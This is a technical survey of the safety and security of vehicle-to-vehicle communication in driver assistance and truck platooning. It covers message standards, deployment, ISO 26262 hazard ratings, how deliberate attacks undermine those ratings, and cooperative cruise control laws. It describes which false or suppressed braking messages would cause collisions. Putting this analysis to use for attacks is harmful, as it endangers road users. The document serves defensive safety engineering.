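# Safety and security of driver assistance systems that use vehicle-to-vehicle communication

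## Driver assistance functions that use messages from other vehicles

Driver assistance systems (ADAS) warn the driver or take over part of the driving, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Most use only the car's own radar, cameras and speed sensors, but some also use radio messages from other vehicles. This is vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. The broader term V2X also covers communication with roadside equipment, networks and pedestrians.

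The emergency braking warning is a typical use. For example, a car, a van and a second car may be driving in that order in one motorway lane, all at 120 km/h, when the front car brakes hard. The driver of the second car cannot see past the van, and the second car's radar also mostly measures the van. Without V2V, the first sign of trouble is the van slowing down, which happens only after its driver has taken about a second to react. The second car covers 33 metres in that time. With V2V, the front car broadcasts a message as it brakes. The second car can receive it within about a tenth of a second, so its driver gets a warning before the van starts to slow down.

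A false message could report that the front car braked when it did not. If the second car only shows a warning, its driver may see nothing wrong and ease off the accelerator. If the second car brakes on its own, the driver behind has to react to a car that slows for no visible reason, much as if its brake controller had failed. The safety of these functions therefore depends partly on their security, especially when a function can brake the car rather than only warn the driver.

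### What V2V adds to radar and cameras

The most obvious benefit of messages from other vehicles is range. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives a range of up to 800 metres for the direct radio in the company's cars. Long-range car radar typically reaches 200 to 250 metres and needs a fairly clear line to its target. A car travelling at 120 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover 800 metres. Hills, buildings and lorries weaken the radio signal and reduce its range, but even a fraction of that distance helps on a bend or behind a van.

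V2V also gives a car information about things that its own sensors cannot detect, even nearby, because of an obstruction or bad weather. The messages can also include what the sender is about to do, whereas radar measures only distance and relative speed, so it detects braking only once the vehicle ahead has begun to slow.

*Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (Op den Camp and van de Sluis, 2020) gives an example of this last point. Three trucks drive at 80 km/h as a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another under cooperative control. A passenger car ahead of them approaches a traffic jam and starts to brake at 3 m/s², which the leading truck's sensors detect 300 metres before the tail of the queue. The leading truck then transmits its intended deceleration and speed, along with the reason. It also limits its own braking to what the weakest-braking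 truck can manage, which it can do because the trucks exchanged their braking capacities when the platoon formed. Braking capacity depends on load, which another truck's radar cannot measure.

Vehicles in a platoon keep short gaps to save fuel and road space. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which maintains the following distance using the car's own sensors, reacts to each change a little late, so in a line of such vehicles light braking at the front can grow into hard braking at the back. A line is "string stable" if disturbances shrink as they travel toward the back. Op den Camp and van de Sluis write that ACC needs fairly large gaps to assure string stability, and that vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication makes it possible at short ones.

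A drawback of using messages from other vehicles is that the receiving car relies on what each sender reports about itself, whereas with radar it takes its own measurements. A digital signature can show that a message arrived unaltered from a sender with valid credentials, but not that the reported speed is correct.

### The messages

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the main European message types and their North American counterpart. The table adds the usual sending rates and the messages that trucks exchange inside a platoon.

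| Message | Content | When a vehicle sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness message (CAM in Europe, BSM in North America) | The sender's position, speed and heading, plus details such as acceleration, turning rate, length and width | Europe: 1 to 10 times a second, depending on movement. North America: normally 10 times a second |
| Event message (DENM in Europe) | The type, place and time of a hazard, such as emergency braking or an accident | When the event occurs, with repeats while it lasts |
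| Collective perception message (CPM) | Objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as nearby cars and pedestrians | Usually 1 to 10 times a second |
| Platoon messages | Intended braking and speed, gap changes, braking limits, requests to join | Control messages continuously and with little delay; management messages less often |

Under the European standard, how often a car sends awareness messages depends on its movement. A car sends a new message when it has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by more than 4 degrees since the last one, within limits of 0.1 and 1 second. At 120 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.12 seconds, so on a motorway it sends at close to the top rate, while a car waiting at a light sends once a second. Gaber and colleagues set the interval in their simulated traffic to a nominal 1 second, the longest the standard allows.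 At that interval, a fast car's reported position can be about 30 metres out of date by the time the next message arrives.

In Europe, a car that brakes in an emergency sends a separate event message, whereas in North America it sets a flag in the awareness message that it would send anyway.

Collective perception messages describe other road users that the sender has detected, whereas awareness messages describe the sender's own state, which it is in a good position to measure. Collective perception is useful because it can alert the receiver to road users who may have no radio, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. However, an error in the sender's camera can then lead to a wrong braking decision in the receiving vehicle.

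### What the functions may do

A convenient way to sort these functions is by authority, meaning how much a function may do without the driver. There are three levels.

- Warning only. The emergency braking warning belongs here. So does the intersection collision warning, which compares the reported movement of another vehicle with the road layout and alerts the driver if the two paths conflict.
- Controlling speed or distance with a driver in charge. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is ACC that also uses the speed and acceleration received from other vehicles. Platooning support for trucks extends the same idea to a whole line.
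- Driving without a driver. Here the vehicle's software makes every decision, and messages are one of its inputs.

The driver assistance function in the receiving car determines how that car responds to a message. The same emergency braking message can light up a dashboard symbol in one car and slow down another.

With a warning function, a false message can cause harm only through the driver's reaction. The driver may brake needlessly or learn to ignore the warnings, which is bad but usually slow to cause harm. A missing message leaves the driver in roughly the same position as without V2V, as long as drivers have not come to rely on the system. Gaber and colleagues describe a car at an intersection that underestimates the risk of a collision because an approaching vehicle has sent false reports, which could lead to a side impact. If the function only warns, that crash also requires a driver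 who took the lack of a warning to mean that the way was clear.

Functions that control distance are different because a false message directly affects the car's motion. A missing message may matter just as much, because the car may be following more closely than it would without V2V. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. Suppose two trucks travel at speed *v* with time gap *T*, and both brake equally hard to a standstill, but the follower starts *d* seconds late. They stop *v*(*T* − *d*) apart, so the follower avoids a collision only if its delay is shorter than its time gap.

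Op den Camp and van de Sluis assess a 2020 platooning concept from ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of trucks from different makers. At the concept's lowest level of automation, a person drives the leading truck. The following trucks accelerate and brake automatically, and a driver in each one steers. The minimum time gap is 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres at 80 km/h, and it can lengthen to 1.5 seconds, for example on a downhill stretch. A driver who needs one second to react would stop 11 metres short of the truck ahead with a 1.5-second gap but would hit it with a 0.8-second gap, so at the shorter gap the driver is not much of a safeguard against a sudden failure of the automatic braking.

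A vehicle without a driver lacks even this safeguard, and its response depends on how the software weighs a message against its other inputs. In the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, three applications turn messages into requests for a certain speed: one follows the vehicle ahead, one responds to emergency braking and one checks for conflicts at intersections. Emergency braking requests take priority, followed by those from the intersection application and then those from vehicle following. If requests have equal priority, the lower speed is used. These rules are sensible if the messages are true, but they also allow a false emergency braking message to override requests from the other two applications.

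The three levels are less distinct in practice than they look in a list. A carmaker can start by using messages from other vehicles for a warning and later feed the same messages to cruise control. The owner may hardly notice the change, but the carmaker has to redo the safety case from the beginning.

### Safety, security and related terms

Engineers use several terms for what can go wrong, each with a different meaning. The motorway example illustrates all of them if we add a lorry behind the second car.

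- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm to people. The second car should stop behind the van without the lorry running into it.
- Security is protection against people who interfere on purpose. A stranger with a transmitter on a motorway bridge should not be able to make the second car brake.
- A hazard is something the vehicle does that could hurt somebody, whatever the cause. Hard braking on a clear road, with the lorry close behind, is one.
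- A threat is a way for somebody to bring about harm deliberately, for instance by sending an emergency braking message while the front car is still cruising.
- Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A fault in the second car's radio unit that replays an old braking message would fall under it. The standard is ISO 26262, which rates such malfunctions by how dangerous they are.
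- Safety of the intended functionality concerns systems that do the wrong thing although nothing has broken, because their design does not suit the situation. Suppose the front car is in fact on the opposite carriageway, and its satellite position is ten metres off, as can happen near tall buildings. The second car brakes for a vehicle that was never in its path. The standard here is ISO 21448.

The false message, the radio fault and the position error all produce the same hazard, and a lorry driver behind the second car may have to brake in each case. Carmakers nevertheless analyse them under different standards (ISO/SAE 21434 covers the false-message attack), and often in different teams.

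V2V also makes it less obvious whether the system to assess is the whole platoon or each truck. Op den Camp and van de Sluis argue for assessing each truck, because each vehicle remains responsible for its own safe behaviour and nobody could test every combination of makes, loads and positions in the line. Since the messages a truck sends often depend on those it has just received, Op den Camp and van de Sluis count received messages among the test conditions, like weather or traffic, and sent messages as part of the truck's performance, like braking. The tests also have to cover each role a truck can have, since a leader and a follower do different jobs.

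This seems the only practical choice for vehicles from different makers. It makes the choice of test messages very important, because a truck that performs well on every truthful message may still perform badly on a false one.

### Deployment in late 2026

Carmakers already sell cars with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication in volume in Europe and China, using two methods that the press does not always distinguish. With direct radio, a car sends data straight to other cars. With a cloud service, it sends data over the mobile network to a server, which forwards it to other cars.

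Volkswagen uses direct radio in Europe under the name Car2X. More than two million of its vehicles have it, according to Autocar's *How two million Volkswagens 'see' hazards before we do* (2026), which cites the company. Car2X uses Wi-Fi p, a variant of Wi-Fi made for vehicles, and needs no mobile reception. Volkswagen lists the hazard alert based on it as standard in the ID.7 and as an option in eight other models, including the Golf, the Tiguan and the ID.4. The car's main user has to switch the alert on. Many of the messages come from the roadside. The German motorway operator has equipped over 1,000 roadworks trailers with transmitters, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network.

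The system mainly warns the driver, for instance of emergency braking or the end of a queue, but it can also affect the car's speed. Volkswagen writes that, with the optional Travel Assist and ACC, the car can slow down "within the system limits" for the end of a queue that is not yet visible. Messages can also help to control acceleration during assisted lane changes on motorways. A car on sale today can therefore slow down for a reported hazard that neither its driver nor its own sensors can confirm at that moment. The risk depends on the system limits, which Volkswagen's description does not give, because easing off the accelerator is much less risky than an emergency stop.

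Volvo's cars share warnings through the cloud. On 26 August 2026 Volvo Cars announced four new alerts, for large animals, for pedestrians and cyclists on or near highways, for roadworks and for accidents ahead. They will come to the EX60, EX90 and ES90 in Europe, the United States and Canada, at dates that may vary by model. The underlying service is active in more than one million Volvos. The data come from other cars and, for accidents, also from traffic management centres, and a European data-sharing scheme can pass them on to other makes. *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians* (Jervis, 2026) calls this "V2V technology", which describes the effect fairly, but it is not V2V in the stricter sense of a direct exchange between vehicles.

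All four alerts concern hazards for which a delay of a few seconds is usually tolerable, and Volvo Cars describes only warnings to the driver, not automatic braking. A server can compare reports from several cars before it passes anything on, whereas a car with direct radio has to assess a message quickly and by itself. But a false report that gets past the server could reach cars far beyond the range of any roadside transmitter.

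In China, vehicle-to-vehicle communication uses C-V2X, a radio technology derived from mobile phone standards that also lets vehicles exchange messages directly. In *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, the journalist 范 (2026) names FAW, SAIC, BYD and NIO among the makers that sell cars with it as standard. Chinese buyers took delivery of 344,000 such cars in the first half of 2026, which was 4.03% of new passenger cars and 13.6% more than a year earlier. 范 mainly describes alerts that warn drivers of a possible collision with the car ahead, a vehicle crossing from behind an obstruction, or a crashed car on the road.

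Carmakers had little reason to pay for a feature that buyers cannot see, and no rule required them to. China has a national standard for the equipment, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements and test methods of vehicular information interactive systems* (2025), but compliance is voluntary. Incentives and rules are now changing. The 2027 edition of C-NCAP, the Chinese crash-rating programme, tightens its three C-V2X tests and adds three more. A draft rule of July 2026 would require direct radio in new commercial coaches and lorries from 25 months after it takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work has begun on a mandatory standard for fitting C-V2X to vehicles. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028.

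The low share of equipped cars affects safety because V2V works only if both vehicles have it. If 4% of cars have it and they are spread evenly, both cars in a random pair have it in roughly one case out of 600. A car on an ordinary road therefore normally receives no messages, and it cannot infer from their absence whether the way ahead is clear. In a platoon, however, each truck has joined by request and its neighbours expect its messages, so missing messages are a sign that something has failed.

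In the United States, the rules cover the radio rather than the car. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserves the band from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz for transport safety, and FCC (2024) contains the final rules for moving that band from DSRC, the older Wi-Fi-based radio, to C-V2X. According to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), these rules let road agencies and companies deploy C-V2X without temporary waivers. DSRC must stop operating on 14 December 2026 under the timetable in FCC (2025). Volkswagen uses a radio from the same family as DSRC in Europe. Because DSRC and C-V2X cannot receive each other's signals, a European Car2X unit would need a different radio for the American market.

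None of this requires carmakers to install anything. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed a V2V requirement for new cars in 2017 and withdrew it in 2023. A House bill that would fund the federal office for intelligent transport systems for another five years was awaiting a floor vote in May 2026, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026).

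## What a hazard analysis assumes and what an attacker changes

Before carmakers design a function in detail, ISO 26262 requires them to work out how it could endanger people. The procedure, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), starts with a malfunction and ends with a rating that determines how strictly engineers have to develop and test the parts involved. HARA deals with faults such as broken sensors and software errors, but much of it also applies to attacks, since they can produce the same hazards. However, some steps rely on faults being accidental, so they underestimate the risk if somebody can cause the fault on purpose.

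### How engineers arrive at a rating

The engineers begin by describing the function and listing how each part of it could go wrong. Many use guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "unintended". For a message that reports a truck's braking, "no" means the message never arrives, "less" means it understates the braking, and "unintended" means it reports braking when there is none.

They then combine each malfunction with driving situations, since sudden braking is dangerous on a busy motorway but harmless in an empty yard. For each combination they choose a class on three scales:

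- Severity (S) runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure (E) is how common the driving situation is. Most drivers meet an E1 situation less than once a year. E2 situations take up less than 1% of driving time, E3 situations 1% to 10%, and E4 situations more than 10%.
- Controllability (C) is how many drivers could avoid the harm: at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2 and fewer than that for C3. C0 means that the situation is controllable in general.

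Together the three classes determine either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest), or a rating of QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Cases with S0 or C0 need no ASIL.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1, C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
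| S2, C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3, C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C3 | A | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers gives the rating in the table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A potentially fatal hazard that drivers can hardly control therefore gets D if the situation is common, but only A if the situation is very rare.

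*Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the last truck in a platoon braking at 3.5 m/s² for no reason. The truck is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), with a car one second, or 25 metres, behind it. If the car's driver did nothing, the car would hit the truck after 3.7 seconds, at a relative speed of about 46 km/h.

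How hard does the driver have to brake? The truck needs 25²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 89 metres to stop, so the car has 89 + 25 = 114 metres. An attentive driver takes 1.55 seconds to react and covers 39 metres in that time. That leaves 75 metres for braking, which requires about 4.2 m/s². Pezzano and colleagues rate the case as follows:

- S3, because they count every collision as potentially fatal.
- E4, because cars often follow a truck at a gap of one second or a little more.
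- C1, because they assume that at least 99% of drivers can manage between 3.1 and 5 m/s².

The sum is 8, so the case gets ASIL B. If the car follows with a 0.8-second gap instead, its driver has to brake harder, at about 4.5 m/s². Yet this case gets only ASIL A, because such short gaps are less common and are rated E3. The lower rating is reasonable for a random fault, which will seldom happen when a car is that close.

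For each case with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, which they may merge with similar ones. A merged goal takes the highest ASIL among its cases. The engineers then derive requirements for the parts of the system from these goals. Each requirement has a safe state, which is an operating mode without unreasonable risk that the system enters if it can no longer meet the requirement.

### Two truck platooning functions, two very different results

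Public hazard analyses of functions that use V2V are rare. Before starting *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (2021), Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone looked for one on truck platooning and found none. The most detailed analysis since then, by Pezzano and colleagues, covers two functions from the ENSEMBLE project.

The platooning support function controls the speed of the following trucks, and a driver in each one remains responsible. After the first safety results, the project raised the minimum time gap from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds, which is 35 metres at 90 km/h. The function brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s² and alerts the driver if harder braking is needed.

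Pezzano and colleagues examined 43 cases for the support function. Only the two versions of unprompted braking described above rated higher than QM. The resulting safety goal, rated ASIL B, is to prevent rear-end collisions after unintended braking. To meet it, they proposed using a notice on the back of the trucks to ask other drivers to keep their distance, and having a test vehicle follow the platoon to warn drivers who came too close.

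These measures would make little sense for a product. The analysis served mainly to make a demonstration on public roads in September 2021 safe, and many of its assumptions hold only for that event:

- The route has no steep gradients, and there is no extreme weather.
- Trained test drivers sit in the trucks for about three hours, during which they stay fully alert. They start to brake no later than 1.8 seconds after the truck ahead does.
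- All systems outside the platooning function work correctly.
- Every truck has automatic emergency braking, which "will always intervene to prevent collision" within the platoon.
- The braking system itself, developed to ASIL D, refuses any request from the platooning function for more than 3.5 m/s².

The result depends most on emergency braking. Suppose a truck brakes at 8 m/s², and the truck behind receives no message and does not slow down. Pezzano and colleagues calculate an impact at 82 km/h, but they still rate the case S0 because they assume that emergency braking will prevent the collision. They rate all cases with missing or understated braking messages S0, either for this reason or because no collision would occur even without emergency braking.

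The driver could not replace emergency braking here, because the 1.8-second delay is longer than the time gap. To compensate, the driver would have to brake harder than the 8 m/s² that the analysis treats as full braking.

The second function, the platooning autonomous function, has a driver only in the leading truck. The time gap can be as short as 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres at 90 km/h. ENSEMBLE did not build this function. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the function conflicts with current law in European countries, such as rules on following distance and driver alertness. Pezzano and colleagues examined 208 cases and derived 16 safety goals, of which ten were rated ASIL D, four ASIL B and two ASIL A. They concluded that the function would need its V2V communication, steering, braking and propulsion control developed to ASIL D.

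The table compares their ratings for similar malfunctions. The messages are about braking in the support function and about the path to follow in the driverless one.

| Malfunction | Support function | Driverless followers |
|---|---|---|
| A following truck brakes for no reason | S3, E4, C1: ASIL B | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |
| A following truck fails to brake | S0: no ASIL | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |
| A message from the truck ahead is missing | S0: no ASIL | S3, E3, C2: ASIL B |
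| A message from the truck ahead is wrong | S0: no ASIL | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |

Unprompted braking shows the effect of authority. In both columns, the person at risk is the driver of an ordinary car behind the platoon. With the support function, the braking is at most 3.5 m/s². The driverless trucks also have to make emergency stops by themselves, so a malfunction can make them brake much harder, and the controllability rating changes from C1 to C3.

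When a driverless following truck fails to brake, nobody can correct the error, and with 7.5 metres to the truck ahead a driver would have almost no time to do so. But part of the difference between the columns comes from the assumptions. Pezzano and colleagues give the support function credit for emergency braking, whereas they rule out any correction within the platooning function for the driverless trucks. The driverless function would look better if it got the same credit, and the support function would look much worse without it.

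For the driverless concept, the hazard analysis rates wrong messages higher than missing ones. A truck that receives no path can still see the road and stay in its lane, so the worst case is a lane change abandoned halfway. A wrong path may cause the truck to brake fully on a motorway. Pezzano and colleagues therefore require each truck to check the path it receives against its own sensor data, and to stop on the hard shoulder if it cannot confirm the path.

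The requirement to send a correct path falls on the truck ahead, which may come from another maker. Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021), in *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*, point out that ISO 26262 was meant for single vehicles and can miss requirements that fall on another vehicle. In their example, a follower has to match the leader's acceleration, so the follower's safety goal also requires the leader not to report a wrong acceleration. An engineer who analyses the leader on its own might consider its acceleration sensor unimportant. Kochanthara and colleagues therefore analyse the group of vehicles as well as each vehicle, though they do not cover security.

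Hazard analysis is still a common way to assess platoons. *Functional Safety-Oriented Risk Analysis of Heavy Vehicle Platooning* (Mikula and Famfulík, 2026) applies it to V2V communication between heavy vehicles and assigns an ASIL to each hazard.

### When the fault is deliberate

Most hazards on the engineers' list remain valid when the cause is an attack. Severity and controllability also remain meaningful, since they describe what happens after the vehicle starts to misbehave. Exposure does not. In ISO 26262, the frequency of a hazardous event is

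f = E × λ

where E is the probability of the driving situation and λ the failure rate of the system. Multiplying the two is correct only if they are independent. Suppose a situation takes up 0.5% of driving time. A random fault then coincides with it once in 200 cases, whereas an attacker who can watch the road may simply wait for it.

The effect of a higher exposure rating depends on the case. For the car that follows the platoon with a gap of less than a second, raising exposure from E3 to E4 changes the ASIL from A to B. The safety goal already has ASIL B because of the more common gap, so its rating stays the same.

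An attacker's choice of timing matters much more for parked trucks. In one of the driverless cases, a platoon forms unexpectedly at a freight hub and a truck starts to move while people are loading it. Pezzano and colleagues rate severity S3 and controllability C3, but they rate exposure E1 because people are seldom in front of the truck, which gives ASIL A. An attacker who can see the yard can choose a moment when someone is there. With E4, the same case would get ASIL D.

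The attacker would still have to make the truck join a platoon, which Pezzano and colleagues allow only at a human operator's request. If the check for that request is sound, the attack fails. However, the ASIL determines how much care goes into the check, and here it is ASIL A, the lowest of the four levels.

Polinori and colleagues included an attack in their hazard analysis for NHTSA. They studied two concepts with an attentive driver in every truck. One controls only the follower's speed, and the other also steers two followers. They rated an attack on a follower's communication ASIL B and an accidental loss of communication ASIL A. Both have the same exposure (E2) and controllability (C3), but the attack has a severity of S3 and the accidental loss S2.

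E2 stands for a situation that most drivers meet a few times a year. That definition suits snow on the road, but it is hard to see what it means for an attack. Polinori and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Their countermeasures (strong security credentials, driver training and drivers who are ready to take over) lower the rating to ASIL A by changing only the controllability class. The credentials should make an attack less likely, but none of the three scales measures how likely an attack is.

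*Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (2009), by Ruddle, Ward and colleagues of the European project EVITA, replaces exposure with a rating of how difficult the attack is, and keeps controllability for attacks that affect safety. Ruddle and colleagues argue that engineers should assume that somebody will carry out every possible attack that offers even a small benefit. They also note that an attack usually takes less effort to repeat once somebody has found it, whereas one broken sensor does not make the next one more likely to break.

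#### Many vehicles at once

A hazard analysis normally considers one fault in one vehicle. Pezzano and colleagues state that the analysis of the driverless trucks covers "one independent malfunction at a time" and that a fault in one truck does not affect how the others perceive the road. This is a fair approximation for random faults, but a single false broadcast can reach every truck in the platoon, and a flaw in shared software exists in every truck that runs it. ENSEMBLE's mix of makes may help because trucks from up to seven makers are unlikely to share all their software, but they do share the platooning protocol.

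It makes little difference to the driver of a car behind the support function's platoon whether one truck brakes at 3.5 m/s² or all of them do, because the driver has to react to the last truck in either case. But if the same false message also reaches other platoons, more drivers will be in this position.

The severity scale does not distinguish one death from ten, because both fall in S3, the top class. Ruddle and colleagues therefore add a class 4 for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. They also move lesser injuries up one class when several vehicles are affected, so light or moderate injuries count as class 2 and severe injuries as class 3. If controllability and attack difficulty stay the same, going from class 3 to class 4 raises the risk by one level on their scale.

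The same problem exists without an attacker. *Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (Nilsson, 2013) treats the platoon as one system and proposes an extra severity class and an ASIL E, because an accident would involve several vehicles. The highest levels in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which Pezzano and colleagues use, are still S3 and ASIL D.

#### Faults that do not go away

A random fault may last, but an attacker can also notice a repair, resume the attack and continue for as long as it takes. Pezzano and colleagues rate braking above 5 m/s² as E1 because they consider it very rare on motorways. An attacker who blocks braking messages for hours does not have to predict when a vehicle will brake that hard, because sooner or later one will.

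With the support function, a driver who notices the problem can switch platooning off and drive manually. The three hours of full alertness matter because a driver on an ordinary nine-hour shift may take longer to notice. The driverless trucks have to stop on the hard shoulder when they receive no usable path. Stopping is a sensible response to a rare fault, but an attacker could force one platoon after another to stop in the same place, and the hard shoulder may not have room for them.

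#### Backups that fail together

Engineers often protect a function with a second system, assuming that the two will not fail at the same time. Emergency braking is the second system for the support function. It protects well against an attacker who can only send or block radio messages, as long as it relies on the truck's own radar and cameras. The braking system's 3.5 m/s² limit is even better, because it works without anyone needing to know whether a message is true.

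The protection is weaker against an attacker who has got into the truck's internal network. Šurković, Hanić and colleagues give an example from a quarry with driverless load carriers in *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*. A single attack that floods a carrier's internal network can delay obstacle detection, block commands and prevent a remote emergency stop. A hazard analysis would list these as separate failures, and engineers might rely on the remote stop in case obstacle detection fails.

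Polinori and colleagues also traced serious hazards back to their causes and identified the collision mitigation system, which brakes when a truck gets too close to something ahead, as the most safety-critical element of the design. This is a reason to question the assumption by Pezzano and colleagues that the corresponding system always works.

A backup can also work as designed and still not help, because it acts on the same false information. To prevent unprompted braking, Pezzano and colleagues require a driverless truck to slow down only when the platooning controller requests it. If a false message causes the controller to request braking, the truck brakes unnecessarily but still meets the requirement. The safe state is to restore the braking the controller requested, possibly with a second braking system, but that system would apply the same wrong value.

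Nilsson suggests using communication between vehicles as redundancy, so that engineers can split an ASIL E requirement among parts with lower ratings. This works for independent faults, but if one attacker can deceive both the radio and the part that is supposed to back it up, the lower ratings are not justified.

### Why security analysts need to know how trucks brake

A security analysis on its own has the opposite weakness. An analyst who knows the message format can establish that an attacker could alter the reported braking, but not whether doing so would cause a crash. Calculations by Pezzano and colleagues show how much the outcome varies. The table gives the impact speed between two trucks travelling 1.4 seconds apart at 90 km/h if emergency braking does not intervene.

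| Actual braking of the truck ahead | 75% reported | 50% reported | 25% reported | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 21 km/h | 30 km/h | 36 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 3.5 m/s² | No collision | 39 km/h | 47 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | No collision | 46 km/h | 57 km/h | 66 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | No collision | 33 km/h | 68 km/h | 82 km/h |

In the bottom row, the function also alerts the driver if the reported braking exceeds 3.5 m/s², which explains the relatively low figure of 33 km/h.

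It may seem odd that reporting 75% of the true value causes a crash when the truck ahead brakes gently but not when it brakes hard. The reason is that gentle braking takes longer, so the error has more time to add up. Let *v* be the speed, *a* the actual braking and *k* the fraction reported. If the follower brakes exactly as reported, it needs

*v*²/(2*a*) × (1 − *k*)/*k*

more metres to stop than the truck ahead. It crashes if this is more than the gap, *vT*, where *T* is the time gap. With *k* = 0.75 and *T* = 1.4 seconds at 90 km/h, that happens whenever the truck ahead brakes at less than about 3 m/s². With the driverless function's gap of 0.3 seconds, it happens at any braking a truck can achieve.

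Large errors cause the worst impacts, but a small error during gentle braking can also cause a collision, and it may be harder to notice because the reported value looks reasonable. Without these figures, a security analyst might concentrate on large errors during emergency stops because they sound the most dangerous. The formula leaves out the follower's radar, which would correct some of the error in a real vehicle. Simulations of cooperative cruise control under attack can include it.

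### Keeping the two analyses separate

Separate teams can still handle safety and security, since the two need different skills and ISO/SAE 21434 already gives attacks a process of their own. ENSEMBLE divided the work this way. It described its measures for secure communication in a separate document, the *Security framework for platooning*, which builds on the existing European system for signing messages. It would be unfair to criticise Pezzano and colleagues for leaving attacks to that document, since ISO 26262 did not require them to do otherwise.

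Šurković and colleagues describe how the two processes can work together. The safety engineers pass their hazards and safety goals to the security analysts, who look for attacks that could cause those hazards and return countermeasures as safety requirements. This avoids a new combined procedure and addresses the researchers' main worry, that a system certified as safe without regard to attacks may still be unsafe.

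The arrangement depends on what the safety engineers pass on. If ENSEMBLE's engineers had passed on only the safety goals of the support function, the security analysts would have received just one, about unprompted braking. They would not have learned about missing braking messages, because S0 cases produce no safety goal, even where the calculated impact is at 82 km/h. The engineers therefore also have to pass on the cases that rated low because the situation is rare or because another system is supposed to help, along with the assumptions behind those ratings, so that the analysts can check whether an attacker could break them.

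The analysts also need figures like those in the table above for the speeds and gaps at which the function will operate. Otherwise they will have to guess which altered values matter.

The safety engineers then have to examine the countermeasures for new hazards. For example, a filter that discards suspicious messages will sometimes discard true ones, which affects the following truck in the same way as a missing message.

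The two teams also have to repeat the exchange when attacks or the vehicle change. Šurković and colleagues note that attackers adapt, so a safety argument that covers attacks needs more frequent review than one that covers only faults. If a maker later lets emergency braking use V2V messages as well as radar, emergency braking is no longer an independent backup against false messages, and the S0 ratings that relied on it need to be reviewed.

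## How false or missing messages cause collisions in cooperative cruise control

With cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), a car's radar can correct part of the error that a false message causes. How much it corrects depends on the control law, the formula that calculates the car's acceleration from measurements and messages. In one widely used CACC law, the radar has so little influence that a modest false value in a message can make the car hit the one ahead.

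Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. Simulators run the actual control law but use simplified models of engines, brakes and radars. They can show which false values make which control laws fail, and why, but they are less reliable for estimating how often real cars would collide, or how hard.

### The control laws for ACC and CACC

Several of the experiments use Plexe, which adds platoons and their radio traffic to the traffic simulator SUMO. Segata, Joerer and colleagues, in *PLEXE*, give its control law for ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC):

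*u* = [(*v*ₚ − *v*) + *λ*(*g* − *Tv*)] / *T*

Here *u* is the acceleration the controller requests, *v* the car's own speed, *v*ₚ the speed of the car ahead, *g* the gap and *T* the time gap. The factor *λ*, 0.1 by default, sets how strongly the car corrects the gap compared with the speed difference. The car accelerates if the car ahead is pulling away or if the gap is longer than the desired distance, *Tv*. All the inputs come from the radar and the car's own speed sensor, so a radio message cannot change the result.

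Plexe's main CACC law keeps the same gap at any speed, 5 metres by default. With the default settings it is

*u* = 0.5*a*ₚ + 0.5*a*₀ − 0.3(*v* − *v*ₚ) − 0.1(*v* − *v*₀) + 0.04(*g* − 5)

where *a* stands for acceleration and the subscript 0 for the leader of the platoon.

| Term | General weight | Default | Source of the data on the other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the car ahead, *a*ₚ | 1 − *C* | 0.5 | Radio |
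| Acceleration of the leader, *a*₀ | *C* | 0.5 | Radio |
| Speed relative to the car ahead, *v* − *v*ₚ | −(2*ξ* − *C*(*ξ* + √(*ξ*² − 1)))*ω* | −0.3 | Radio |
| Speed relative to the leader, *v* − *v*₀ | −*C*(*ξ* + √(*ξ*² − 1))*ω* | −0.1 | Radio |
| Gap error, *g* − 5 | *ω*² | 0.04 | Radar |

The setting *C* (default 0.5) divides the weight between the leader and the car ahead, *ξ* (default 1) is the damping, and *ω* (default 0.2) sets how quickly the controller responds.

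Only one of the five terms uses the radar. The simulated radar also supplies the speed of the car ahead, but Eclipse SUMO's source code (*MSCFModel_CC.cpp*) overwrites that value with the speed from the radio message.

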